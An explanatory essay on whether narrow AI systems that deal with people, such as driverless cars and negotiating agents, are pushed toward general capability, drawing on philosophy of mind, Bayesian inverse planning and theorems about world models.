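# Does competent interaction with people force narrow AI systems toward general capability?

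## What would it mean for a narrow system to be forced toward general capability?

A driverless car approaches a crossing where a person is standing at the kerb, and its software has a second or two to predict whether they will step out. The person's speed doesn't help, because they are standing still. Useful clues include a glance at the traffic, a child's hand in theirs, a friend waving from the far side, or a bus stop two metres away. A human driver makes sense of such clues by guessing what the person wants. This is intention modelling, which means inferring what a person is trying to do in order to predict or influence what they do next. Psychologists use the broader term theory of mind for the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour.

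A narrow system is an AI system built and deployed to do one bounded kind of task, such as driving a car. General capability is the ability to do many unrelated tasks well, including tasks the system was not built for. Narrow systems are often considered safe because a machine that can only drive cannot write malware or persuade a bank clerk to transfer money. But driving, bargaining and answering complaints all involve dealing with people, whose reasons for acting can come from any part of their lives. If a system needs some understanding of those reasons to do its one job, its makers may end up building something much more general than they wanted.

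The difficulty is greatest in an open setting, where nobody can list in advance the situations and behaviours that can occur. A fenced-off warehouse is almost a closed setting, but a city street may have a funeral procession one day and a film crew the next, and people there change their behaviour once they learn how the cars react.

### What "general" runs together

Much of the confusion on this subject comes from the word "general", which covers at least three properties. Breadth of knowledge is how much of the world a system has information about, regardless of what it can or may do with that information. Breadth of skill is the range of tasks it can do well. Autonomy is how far it chooses and pursues actions without a person directing it. An encyclopaedia on a disk has broad knowledge but no skills or autonomy. A robotaxi has a good deal of autonomy and very few skills. A chatbot that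 explains chemistry and drafts contracts, but only on request, has broad knowledge and skills with little autonomy.

Researchers already distinguish a system's generality from its autonomy. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly general capability at human level or above. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes it as separating how well a system performs from how many things it can do, and grading autonomy on a further axis. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also treat autonomy and generality as separate dimensions, alongside efficacy and the complexity of a system's goals. One of the four systems they profile is a car from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they also object to treating generality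 as a yes-or-no property and propose five levels of it, which means a system can move toward general capability without reaching it.

These scales grade performance on tasks rather than knowledge, and the DeepMind scheme deliberately excludes the processes behind a performance. This is reasonable for comparing products, but contact with people affects a system's knowledge first. A driving system could hold information about funerals, school holidays and street robbery while still only steering, braking and accelerating. It takes a further argument to show that such knowledge leads to broader skills, and another to show that it leads to more autonomy.

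### The argument in three premises

With those distinctions in hand, the worry comes to this:

1. Competence with people requires modelling their intentions.
2. In open settings, modelling intentions requires broad models of the world and of society.
3. Broad models remove the safety that narrowness gave.

The premise about intentions would be false if a system could interact competently with people using only surface regularities. In a May 2019 blog post, *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that Tesla's system, and probably every other self-driving system, ignored brake lights and turn signals and relied only on the positions and movements of other cars. A car that drove well this way would be a counterexample. So would a car that slowed for everyone near a kerb, regardless of their intentions, if its passengers would tolerate the slower journey.

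Even if the car needs to model intentions, it may not need broad capability. At the crossing, all that matters is whether the person steps out or stays put, and their reasons matter only to the extent that they change the odds. Gaze and posture may carry most of that information, and driving researchers have measured how well small models can use them to predict what the person will do.

The effect on safety depends on what made the narrow system safe to begin with. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues in the *Executive summary* of Keep the Future Human (2025) that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Systems that lack one of the three can remain controllable tools, and Aguirre's chapter on such tools counts AI that is autonomous but not general among the least problematic kinds. By this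 reasoning, a robotaxi has a smaller safety margin than it seems to, because it is already autonomous and good at its task, and only its limited scope keeps it from combining all three. But Aguirre uses generality to mean scope and adaptability, and a car that knows a great deal about people may still do nothing but drive. A different safety argument, that AI systems should not contain models of humans at all, would still count against such a car.

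### How strong a word is "forced"?

People who say that driving "needs" general intelligence may be making any of three claims, which differ in strength. The strongest is that no system without general intelligence could do the job, however it was built. Supporting that requires a proof, or at least an argument that covers designs nobody has tried yet. A more modest claim is that a compact, narrow driving system may be possible, but current training methods don't produce one that is reliable enough, while they do produce broader models that are. Evidence for this comes from comparing narrow and broad systems on the same job. The weakest claim is that a narrow system would work, but adapting a general model is cheaper than collecting the data and writing the special cases for a dedicated one.

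The reason a system is forced toward breadth affects what can be done to keep it narrow. If breadth is necessary in principle, a regulator who wants only narrow systems has to give up on using AI for the job. If breadth is needed only because of present methods, research may remove the pressure. If the reason is money, a rule or a subsidy could keep the system narrow, at a cost that can be estimated.

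These claims are easy to confuse. In the replies to *AGI is easier than robotaxis*, a 2023 post by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, one commenter summarised the AI researcher Yann LeCun as thinking that self-driving was possible with the AI of the day but would take immense engineering, including hard-wired behaviour for unusual cases. That is a claim about cost. The commenter added that LeCun thinks "we basically need AGI" for reliable and satisfying driving, because the car would have to understand the world as a human does. That is at least a claim about performance, and perhaps also one about principle.

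### Where the breadth can sit

Even a job that needs breadth may not need it in the deployed machine. Engineers can train a small model on the outputs of a large, broadly informed one (a technique called distillation) and deploy only the small one. People can also provide the breadth by helping the system when it gets stuck. In other cases, the deployed model itself is broad, as when a company directly deploys a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks.

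Robotaxis already rely on people in this way. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes staff who answer requests from the driving system with advice that the system can use or reject. They do not watch the cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote specialists help with cases that call for human judgement, such as an unusual road closure.

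It is hard to tell how much of the understanding these people supply. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) covers seven American companies, all of which refused to disclose how often their helpers step in. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, and its staffing figures imply about 340 miles for each hour that one helper is on duty. At that ratio, help could be very rare, or every helper could be constantly busy, answering a one-minute request for about every six miles driven.

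Relying on a remote helper's judgement also has a limit, because the car needs some of the same understanding to catch the helper's mistakes. In one incident in the senator's report, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper. The car's system could have rejected the advice but did not.

### From "AI-complete" to the robotaxi debate

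People have long suspected that a modest-looking task may require solving the whole problem of intelligence. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, uses *AI-complete* for problems whose solution presupposes human-level machine intelligence. Its examples are seeing as well as a human and understanding natural language. Both look like modules that could be built separately, but every attempt up to 2003 had failed because of the amount of context they seemed to require. The Alignment Forum's *AI-Complete* page credits the term to the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo, who modelled it on "NP-complete". In complexity theory, a fast method for any one NP-complete problem would yield fast methods for a large class of problems. Translation was called AI-complete because understanding arbitrary sentences seems to take broad general knowledge. The premise about breadth applies the same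 reasoning to dealing with pedestrians.

Large language models (systems trained to predict text) can now translate, among many other tasks. This gives both camps some support. The models handle the supposedly impossible problem without anyone having first built a complete human-level mind, but they have extremely broad knowledge.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has tried to make the term exact. On Yampolskiy's definition, which the Alignment Forum page reproduces, a problem C is AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

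- C is an AI problem, meaning one that a human could solve.
- Some polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size) converts any AI problem into C.

Driving would qualify only if one could turn any problem, such as a legal question, into a traffic situation in which the car's manoeuvre gave the answer. A user called Viliam, replying to kraemahz (2022), *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, jokingly offered such a conversion for ethical dilemmas. A barrier with two gates appears in front of a fast-moving car, and each gate is inscribed with the consequence of driving through it. As a formal reduction this more or less works, at least for questions with two answers. It also shows why the formal definition is a poor guide to taxis, since it covers any traffic situation someone could devise and not just those a taxi company has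 to handle in practice.

The post that prompted the joke was a serious one on LessWrong. In it, kraemahz granted that cars like Waymo's could operate in constrained urban environments, but argued that without those constraints they would have to predict how other agents, some of them hostile, will act and react. People might box the car in, throw paint at its sensors, stand in its path to delay it, or pose as road workers in order to rob it. A commenter on *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?*, a 2023 LessWrong discussion, made the same point about ordinary traffic. The commenter argued that drivers notice erratic pedestrians and negotiate small breaches of the rules at junctions, and that there are too many odd possibilities to train for one by one. Even so, the commenter thought computing power at the level of a cat or a small dog "might eventually be up to the task". It is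 therefore possible to think that driving is mostly a matter of anticipating other creatures without thinking that it requires a human-level mind.

The objectors on kraemahz's thread doubted that people handle such attacks well either, for example when somebody stands in front of their car to delay them. The user quanticle concluded that the rules people follow differ from the written rules, and that engineers should build the car to do what a human would. ChristianKl added that a car only has to make the kind of decision that humans make in a few seconds, which leaves out much of what a general intelligence could do.

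ChristianKl also gave the best test case in the thread, which came from a woman who grew up in Karachi. When the roads there are quiet and a motorcycle tries to pull up beside you at a red light, you drive off, because the rider may be about to rob you. A driverless car could learn to do this from recordings of local drivers without any information about robbery. But it wouldn't know the reason for the custom, so it would have no basis for adapting when the robbers changed their method. Viliam expected them to change it, and predicted crimes designed around driverless cars, such as a group blocking the road because the car will always stop.

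How much this matters depends on how often it happens. One of Kokotajlo's commenters observed that people drive many millions of miles between fatal accidents, and some of those miles may present problems that only a general intelligence could solve. Another replied that a car only has to drive better than typical human drivers, who crash through inattention. Let *r* be the rate per mile of situations in which only broad understanding would prevent a crash, and *m* the rate per mile of crashes from human lapses that a car with good sensors would avoid. Other things being equal, the narrow car is safer than a human driver whenever *r* is smaller than *m*. Which rate is larger seems to me the crux of the dispute, and it has to be settled by measurement. Whether a narrow car is good enough also depends on the standard the public sets. A third commenter thought that matching human drivers would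 never be enough and that the cars would have to be nearly perfect, including in choosing when to break a rule.

Kokotajlo's own post gives a reason to doubt that a difficult task requires broad capability. Kokotajlo argued that AGI might well arrive before robotaxis, defined as at least a million ordinary rides a day with no human watching and ready to take over. The reasons had little to do with understanding people. A car has to carry its computer on board, which limits the size of the model, and a mistake on the road can kill, whereas a chatbot can recover from a mistake by apologising. Brooks had assumed the reverse order in 2019, reasoning that a self-driving car does not need human-level general intelligence but anything with such intelligence could certainly drive, so AGI must be at least as far off as full self-driving. When a reader insisted that full autonomy would take an almost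 complete AGI, Brooks was "not so sure", and expected that changes to the roads would help the cars first.

Waymo's driverless service has since spread, reaching 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). State regulator's data show that it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That is about 51,000 rides a day in one state, a twentieth of Kokotajlo's threshold. A commercial driverless service on public streets therefore did not require AGI. Whether AGI is needed for a car to drive anywhere a human can, without human help, is still an open question, because Waymo's cars work in chosen cities and can ask people for help.

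## Does understanding a person's reasons require knowing about everything the person might think about?

The best argument that a system must, in principle, have broad knowledge to deal with people comes from decades-old work in the philosophy of mind. It combines a claim about what a person's beliefs depend on with a claim about what it takes to follow someone else's thinking. If both claims held without exception, no narrow system could understand people in an open setting, however it was designed.

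### Anything can matter

The claim about beliefs comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that parts of the mind are modules, mechanisms that each do one kind of job, such as working out the grammar of a sentence. A module's most important feature is that it can use only a small store of information. In a visual illusion, for example, you can measure two lines and know that they are equally long, but still see one as longer because your knowledge doesn't reach the visual system.

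Deciding what to believe seems to work differently, and Fodor argued for this by analogy with science. A scientist testing a hypothesis cannot say in advance which established facts will bear on it. Even botany might constrain astronomy, if someone found the connection. Everyday beliefs look similar. Whether you expect rain on Saturday depends on the forecast, but also on whether you think the friend who read it to you was joking. *Holism Without Tears*, a paper on this debate, associates the idea with the philosopher W. V. Quine's "web of belief", in which anything can conceivably bear on anything else. On this view, someone trying to predict people cannot list the relevant subjects beforehand.

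But usually much less matters to a person's reasoning than could matter. Scientists can work slowly and share the work, but a pedestrian has about a second to decide and cannot consult everything they know. In *On Fodor's Problem*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers cites an argument that minds must consist wholly or largely of modules, since otherwise their computations would be intractable. If that is right, the pedestrian's decision draws on a small selection of their beliefs, and a predictor could use only those beliefs.

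A person uses only a small part of what they know at any one time, but that part changes and can come from any subject, such as a bus timetable today and a lost dog tomorrow. Philosophers use the name "frame problem" for the puzzle of how a reasoner finds what is relevant without checking everything it knows.

### Following someone else's thinking

The philosopher Jane Heal denied that a general theory of how minds work is enough to predict a person whose reasons can come from anywhere. *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (Heal, 1994) discusses a dispute over how people predict one another. "Theory theorists" hold that we apply a largely unconscious theory of how beliefs, desires and actions interact, while "simulationists" hold that we use our own thinking to follow the other person's. Heal located the real disagreement in whether the ability to think about thoughts is separable from the ability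 to think about their subject matter. Theory theorists are committed to saying that knowing about bank rates doesn't help you think about someone else's thoughts about bank rates, whereas Heal held that you need that knowledge.

Suppose a homeowner wants to sell and believes that bank rates will rise next month. To predict whether they will accept a low offer today, you need more than the general principle that people act on their beliefs to get what they want. You also need to know that more expensive mortgages mean fewer buyers, and therefore a worse price for anyone who waits. Those steps are economics, and you go through them much as the seller does. Heal granted that people also know some generalities about belief and desire, but on this view, a specific prediction requires entertaining the other person's thoughts and working out where they lead.

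Researchers have built AI systems that temporarily adopt another agent's beliefs as hypotheses and derive what follows from them. Barnden calls this simulative reasoning in *Simulative Reasoning, Commonsense Psychology and Artificial Intelligence*. Such a system can follow a person's reasoning only on subjects that it can reason about itself.

Heal supported the claim by arguing that someone who wonders "what if the bridge is closed?" uses the same grasp of bridges as someone who believes that it is closed. It makes no sense to credit them with one theory of actual bridges and another of possible ones, and Heal thought the same about our own thoughts and other people's. Heal also objected to the rival view, theory theory. A theory detailed enough to give specific predictions would have to include a solution to the frame problem, and theory theorists have to suppose that small children already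 know that solution.

Still, Heal's claim is narrower than the argument about AI requires. Heal was describing how people understand each other in ordinary life, and left open whether somebody might one day do it differently. Heal was sympathetic to the stronger view that no scientific theory could ever replace simulation, but did not claim to have made it plausible. A machine trained on millions of recorded encounters might understand people in a different way.

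In *Rethinking Co-Cognition* (1998), a reply to Heal, the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich stress that Heal's claim is also limited to the move from thoughts you already know about to further thoughts. A self-driving car at a crossing starts with a pedestrian's posture and glance, before it knows any of their thoughts. People also reason badly. If the homeowner gets the economics backwards, an observer who reasons correctly will predict the wrong answer. Heal had suggested limiting simulation to rational thinking, but Nichols and Stich object that no intuitive standard of rationality separates the predictions people get right from the ones they get wrong.

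If Heal is mistaken and a system can predict sellers from a stored theory of what people infer about bank rates, the system doesn't have to do any economics. It still needs broad knowledge of what people commonly think about economics, dogs, buses and the weather. But it doesn't need to reason well about any of these subjects, so we can no longer infer broad skill from broad knowledge.

How much skill a predictor needs also depends on how detailed the prediction has to be. You have to play about as well as a chess champion to predict the champion's next move, but you hardly need to know the rules to predict that the champion will stay seated until the game is over. Most of the predictions a self-driving car has to make about pedestrians are similarly coarse, while a negotiator often has to predict the other side's specific next move.

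### The same problem as a formula

Cognitive scientists have put the inference from behaviour to reasons into mathematical form. Planning runs from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, modelled how people run it backwards, from the actions they see to the goal that probably produced them. With Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, this becomes:

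P(goal | action, environment) ∝ P(action | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". You calculate the product on the right for every possible goal, then scale the results so they add up to 1. The first factor, the likelihood, is the probability that someone with that goal would act this way. Baker and colleagues calculate it by assuming people plan roughly rationally, so they usually take the most efficient route to what they want. The second factor, the prior, is how probable the goal was before the person did anything.

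Take the person at the kerb again, with invented numbers. They look up the road. Someone who means to cross does this with probability 0.8, and someone who doesn't with probability 0.3. On an ordinary stretch of pavement, suppose that one person in five standing there means to cross, which is a prior of 0.2. Then the probability that this person means to cross is

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.4.

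Now suppose that a bus is pulling in on the far side, which raises the prior to 0.6. The same look gives

(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8.

In both cases the look multiplies the odds of crossing by about 2.7, while the arrival of the bus multiplies them by 6. With these numbers, knowing that people cross roads to catch buses changes the prediction more than watching the person does.

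The prediction also depends on which goals the system considers. Suppose that outside a theatre at closing time, 20% of the people at the kerb mean to cross, 40% want a taxi and 40% are standing about. People who want a taxi look up the road 90% of the time, and the other two groups look as often as before. If someone looks, the probability that they mean to cross is only 0.25, and the probability that they want a taxi is 0.56. A system that uses the figures from the ordinary pavement and doesn't include wanting a taxi among the possible goals would still put the probability of crossing at 0.4.

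A single extra statistic can correct that mistake, however. Recordings made outside theatres would show that people there who don't cross look up the road 60% of the time, which brings the estimate down to 0.25. A car can likewise learn that people cross more when there is a bus opposite, without knowing what buses are for. This works well if each clue has its own fixed effect. Twenty yes-or-no clues that each multiply the odds by some factor require only twenty factors. If the effect of each clue depends on the others, there are over a million combinations, and most will be too rare to learn one by one. With people, the effect of one clue often does depend on others. A bus is a reason to cross unless its sign reads "out of service" or the person has just got off it. Anyone who knows why people want buses can handle both exceptions without having seen them before.

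So the formula is tiny, and nearly all the knowledge is in the prior and the list of goals. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the inference takes strong prior knowledge of what is in people's minds. They could supply that knowledge themselves in their experiments, where volunteers watched a dot move through a simple maze, towards one of three marked goals in the first two experiments. They also sketch, but do not implement, a more general version of the theory with boxes for general world knowledge and general preferences.

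Their working model also assumes that the moving figure can see the whole maze, so its beliefs always match the facts. That assumption would be dangerous on a street, where a pedestrian may not have noticed the car. In *The Theory of Mind Utility*, Gurney and Marsella (2026) similarly criticize this family of models for generally taking people's beliefs as given instead of inferring them from what each person has seen and heard, and from whom.

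### Why watching people is not enough

Part of the missing knowledge is what people want, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of watching people is enough to learn it. They model a person as two components. A reward function *R* specifies how much the person values each outcome, and a planner *p*, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns those values into behaviour π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. An observer sees only π and tries to infer *R* and *p*.

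For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function, because one possible planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward. A pedestrian who waits for a gap in the traffic may want to cross safely and be good at planning. The same behaviour fits someone who wants to be run over but is so bad at planning that they always do the opposite of what would achieve it.

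Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reveal what the person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of both adds very little to the program, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Explanations in which the person wants nothing and just behaves this way are simpler still. Some of this rests on informal argument about what counts as a reasonable programming language. They conclude that the observer has to bring assumptions about people that no amount of behaviour can supply.

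This result supports the case for breadth less than it may seem to. The proof assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so the only uncertainty is about what the person wants. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by one of the paper's authors, compares this with two physical theories that make identical predictions, so that either can be used for predicting. The ambiguity is therefore harmless for a car that only has to avoid people.

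A person's reasons matter for a system that is supposed to serve that person. A customer who pays every month for a subscription they never use may like having it available, or may have forgotten to cancel. Both explanations predict another payment next month, but they call for different advice. A reminder would help to tell them apart, but only if you assume that the customer will act sensibly once reminded. The system may need little more than assumptions like this one. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call for simple assumptions, and "people mostly avoid what hurts them" is short enough to write into a narrow system by hand.

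### Roles and rules

Much everyday prediction may not involve reasons at all. You can predict that a cashier will ask for payment without knowing what the cashier is thinking about. The prediction can come from a stored sequence of expected events, which early AI researchers called a script. *The Institutional Stance* (Jara-Ettinger and Dunham, 2025) argues that people have a second intuitive theory, as powerful as their theory of minds, which treats an encounter as a set of roles with rules attached. *Roles guide rapid inferences about agent knowledge and behavior* (Aaron Baker, Dunham and Jara-Ettinger) reports that just reading the word "mechanic" creates expectations about what the person knows and will do. *Naïve normativity*, a post on a philosophy of mind blog, describes how people can predict behavior without mind-reading, by matching the situation to the group's norms and expecting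 a person to do what someone in their role should do.

This reply undercuts the argument's starting point, since Fodor's and Heal's claims matter only when behaviour depends on what the person concludes. It applies to traffic at a signalled junction, most refund requests, and much of what looks at first like mind-reading, such as knowing that a school crossing guard who steps into the road will stay there until the children are across.

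Rules stop helping, though, when someone breaks or exploits them, as with the fake road workers that kraemahz imagined. They also give little help with bargaining. You can infer from someone's role as a buyer that they want a lower price, but not the price at which they will walk away. A system also has to know the rules, which differ between funerals, picket lines and street markets, and from city to city. It could rely on them without understanding why anyone mourns or strikes, but it would still need wide knowledge of society.

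Gurney and Marsella suggest how rules and reasons might fit together. In their account, people start to reconstruct someone's beliefs when the situation is not enough to explain what that person is doing. They then build a small model for the occasion, containing only the relevant people, objects and beliefs. A narrow system that worked this way might need to model minds only occasionally, and only a little at a time. But Gurney and Marsella leave open how the mind comes up with candidate models. This brings back the frame problem, because even a small model may draw on a very large store of knowledge.

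### Looking only a second or two ahead

Driving also has the advantage that most of its predictions look only a short time ahead. Someone on foot covers about a metre and a half in a second, so there are few places they can be by the end of it. To predict the next action using inverse planning, Baker and colleagues average its probability under each goal, weighted by how probable each goal is. A short prediction therefore doesn't need to distinguish between goals that lead to the same next step. At the crossing, a pedestrian's many possible reasons can be merged into two groups, those that lead them to step out and those that lead them to stay put.

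Their maze experiments support this somewhat, although they measured how well each model matched volunteers' judgements, not how well it predicted real pedestrians. One model was a crude rule that used only the latest movement, treating whatever the figure had just moved towards as its goal. When volunteers judged in hindsight where the figure had been going at an earlier moment, the crude rule correlated with their judgements at 0.91, against 0.95 for the best inverse-planning model. When volunteers had to predict the figure's route from a new starting point, an extended version of the rule correlated with their predictions at only 0.54, against 0.97 for a model that allowed for errands on the way.

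Merging goals shortens the list but doesn't supply the prior probabilities. The arriving bus still doubles the probability of "steps out", and the car must get that information from recordings of similar streets or from some understanding of buses. Driving sometimes requires longer-range predictions too, for example when a car has to decide whether to wait behind a delivery van or pull out around it.

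A short time horizon hardly simplifies bargaining. If a buyer offers to pay a supplier in ninety days, the supplier's answer depends on what they expect to happen before then, which could include a loan falling due, a rival opening a factory or a daughter's wedding. Each possibility calls for a different counter-offer, so they can't be grouped into two outcomes.

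## Do theorems show that a competent agent must contain a broad world model?

A theorem covers every system that meets its assumptions, so it can rule out designs that nobody has thought of yet, which philosophical arguments struggle to do. Several theorems connect an agent's performance to the world model it must contain. A world model is an internal representation that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions, though researchers use the term loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, applies it to anything from video generators to learned simulators, and adds that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. The question for a self-driving car or a bargaining program is how much its world model must capture.

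### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) gives the usual summary, "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. Taken literally, the summary would mean that a self-driving car must be a model of pedestrians if it copes well with them.

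Conant and Ashby proved something weaker. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the theorem covers only the simplest of the regulators that make outcomes as predictable as possible, and it assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. Richens, Abel and colleagues object in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the proof shows only that such a regulator always does the same thing in the same state. Even a regulator that does the same thing in every state meets that condition. For example, if always driving at walking pace made a car's journeys as predictable as possible, that behavior would count as a "model" of the pedestrians, although nobody could use it to predict what they would do.

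Other researchers have tried to repair the theorem. A 2025 version by Virgo and co-authors covers agents that see only part of their surroundings, but it shows only that an outside observer can interpret a successful agent as having beliefs. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) proves that the more a regulator simplifies the world's output, the more likely it is to share information with the world. An engineer couldn't use either result to work out how much a driving system has to know about people.

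### Competence at many goals

Stronger conclusions follow if the agent must be good at many things. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. For example, suppose people in one town put up umbrellas and run across the road when it rains. A self-driving car that stays in that town can use umbrellas to predict running, but if it moves to a sunny city where people carry umbrellas for shade, it needs to have learned that rain causes the running.

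The 2025 paper by Richens and colleagues keeps the environment the same and varies the goals. It assumes:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in.
- The chance that an action leads to a given next state depends only on the current state and the action, and never changes.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions to choose from.

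A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. A regret bound requires the agent's chance of success on every goal up to depth *n* to be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. With δ = 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

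Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can work out the environment's probabilities. If *P* is the true chance that an action leads to some state, and *P̂* is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.15 at depth 21 and about 0.05 at depth 201. The agent's behaviour therefore contains a world model, whatever its architecture or training, and an agent that can achieve longer goals must have a more accurate one.

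### Reading a model off an agent's bets

To illustrate the method of recovery, suppose a car is trying to edge out of a side road, and drivers on the main road yield with probability 0.7. We give the car's software a goal that requires it to edge out ten times. Before starting, it must bet either that at most *k* drivers will yield or that more than *k* will. We repeat this for each value of *k*.

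| *k* | Chance of at most *k* yields | Chance of more than *k* yields |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The best possible agent bets on "more than *k*" up to *k* = 6 and switches to "at most *k*" at *k* = 7. Dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7. The switch comes at 7 whenever the true probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74, so this estimate is rough. With a hundred attempts, the range is only about one percentage point wide.

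Even an imperfect agent with δ = 0.1 has to switch at 7, because betting the wrong way at 6 or 7 would reduce its chance of success by far more than a tenth of the achievable maximum. With δ = 0.5 it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8. A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, because the agent takes one step to bet and two steps in each attempt, one to get into position and one to obtain the right outcome.

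Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average when the agent did well on average at long goals.

In the driving example, we recover a frequency. The agent's bets don't show whether drivers yield out of courtesy or fear of damaging their cars, and an agent could place them all correctly without representing either motive. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that even a perfect set of such probabilities does not generally determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently, for example whether the driver who refused to yield would have yielded if the agent had approached more slowly.

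The guarantee is also weak for rare events. For an event with probability 0.001, the permitted error at depth 201 and with δ = 0.1 is about 0.003, three times the probability. An agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the regret bound. This matters because the case for broad understanding seemed strongest for rare events, such as a robber posing as a road worker.

An agent that looks only one step ahead may need no world model at all. To choose the action most likely to make a driver yield now, it only has to know which action is best, not whether that action works 30% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover anything about the probabilities from the choices of even a perfect one-step agent. Much of driving involves looking only a second or two ahead, but it can still take more than one step, because a step in the theorem is a single action.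 Edging into traffic, for example, takes several.

### Adding people

The theorem doesn't explicitly include other people, but *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to add them. If everyone else follows a fixed strategy, so that the chance of each of their actions depends only on the current situation, the environment's probabilities can include their behaviour, as they did in the driving example. This method stops working if drivers learn that the car always backs down and stop yielding to it, unless the description of each state includes what they have learned.

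People's intentions are also hidden, but Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees everything relevant. They left the case of hidden states open, and at least two papers took it up in 2026. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose partly at random.

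Nayebi's result comes closest to the problem of predicting people. Suppose two pedestrians look identical at this moment. One ran to the kerb as a bus pulled in opposite, and will cross with probability 0.8. The other has just got off a bus, and will cross with probability 0.2. A system with a record of what each of them did can predict correctly 80% of the time, while a system without one must treat them alike and will be right only half the time, or 37.5% less often. Nayebi proves more generally that an agent that performs well on average must have a memory that distinguishes between any histories that call for opposite, confident predictions, at least if those histories come up often enough.

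But the agent has to remember only the differences that affect its predictions. As Nayebi puts it, "Necessity is task-relative". The car has to distinguish the two pedestrians, but it still doesn't need to know where the first one is going.

### How broad must the model be?

According to these results, an agent's world model must be as broad as the goals the agent can achieve, so a system with few goals in a bounded domain needs only a bounded model. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove that agents able to carry out a set of intended actions must have a partial world model, one that makes predictions only for some situations and actions. In their experiments with robots on a tabletop, planning with a partial model earned higher rewards than planning with a full one.

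In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) work out how much information about its environment an agent with a single goal must contain. They assume that every possible environment is equally likely beforehand and that the agent sees the current state. A fixed rule of behaviour optimal for one goal then carries exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, just enough to write down which action to take in each state. A full model of the same environment has 1,900 independent probabilities.

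A single goal can still require a system to store a lot of information if there are many states. Twenty yes-or-no clues about a street give about a million states, and with two actions the formula gives about a million bits, or 128 kilobytes. Forty clues would take about 137 gigabytes. Real streets are much more regular than environments drawn at random, so a system that found the regularities could store far less. Some general understanding of why people do things might be the most compact way to store those regularities, but none of these theorems shows that it is the only way. The theorems also assume a fixed list of states, which an open setting lacks.

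The 2025 result is less reassuring in one respect for anyone who wants to keep a system narrow, because its proof only requires the agent to be good at a small, specially chosen set of simple goals. Richens and colleagues point out that learning such a set gives an agent enough information, in principle, to achieve any goal in that environment. A car that had learned to predict yielding over long sequences might therefore contain the information it would need to box another driver in. That would be a new skill, though still confined to the streets the car knows. The car would also need a way to plan with the information, and the theorem establishes only that the information is there.

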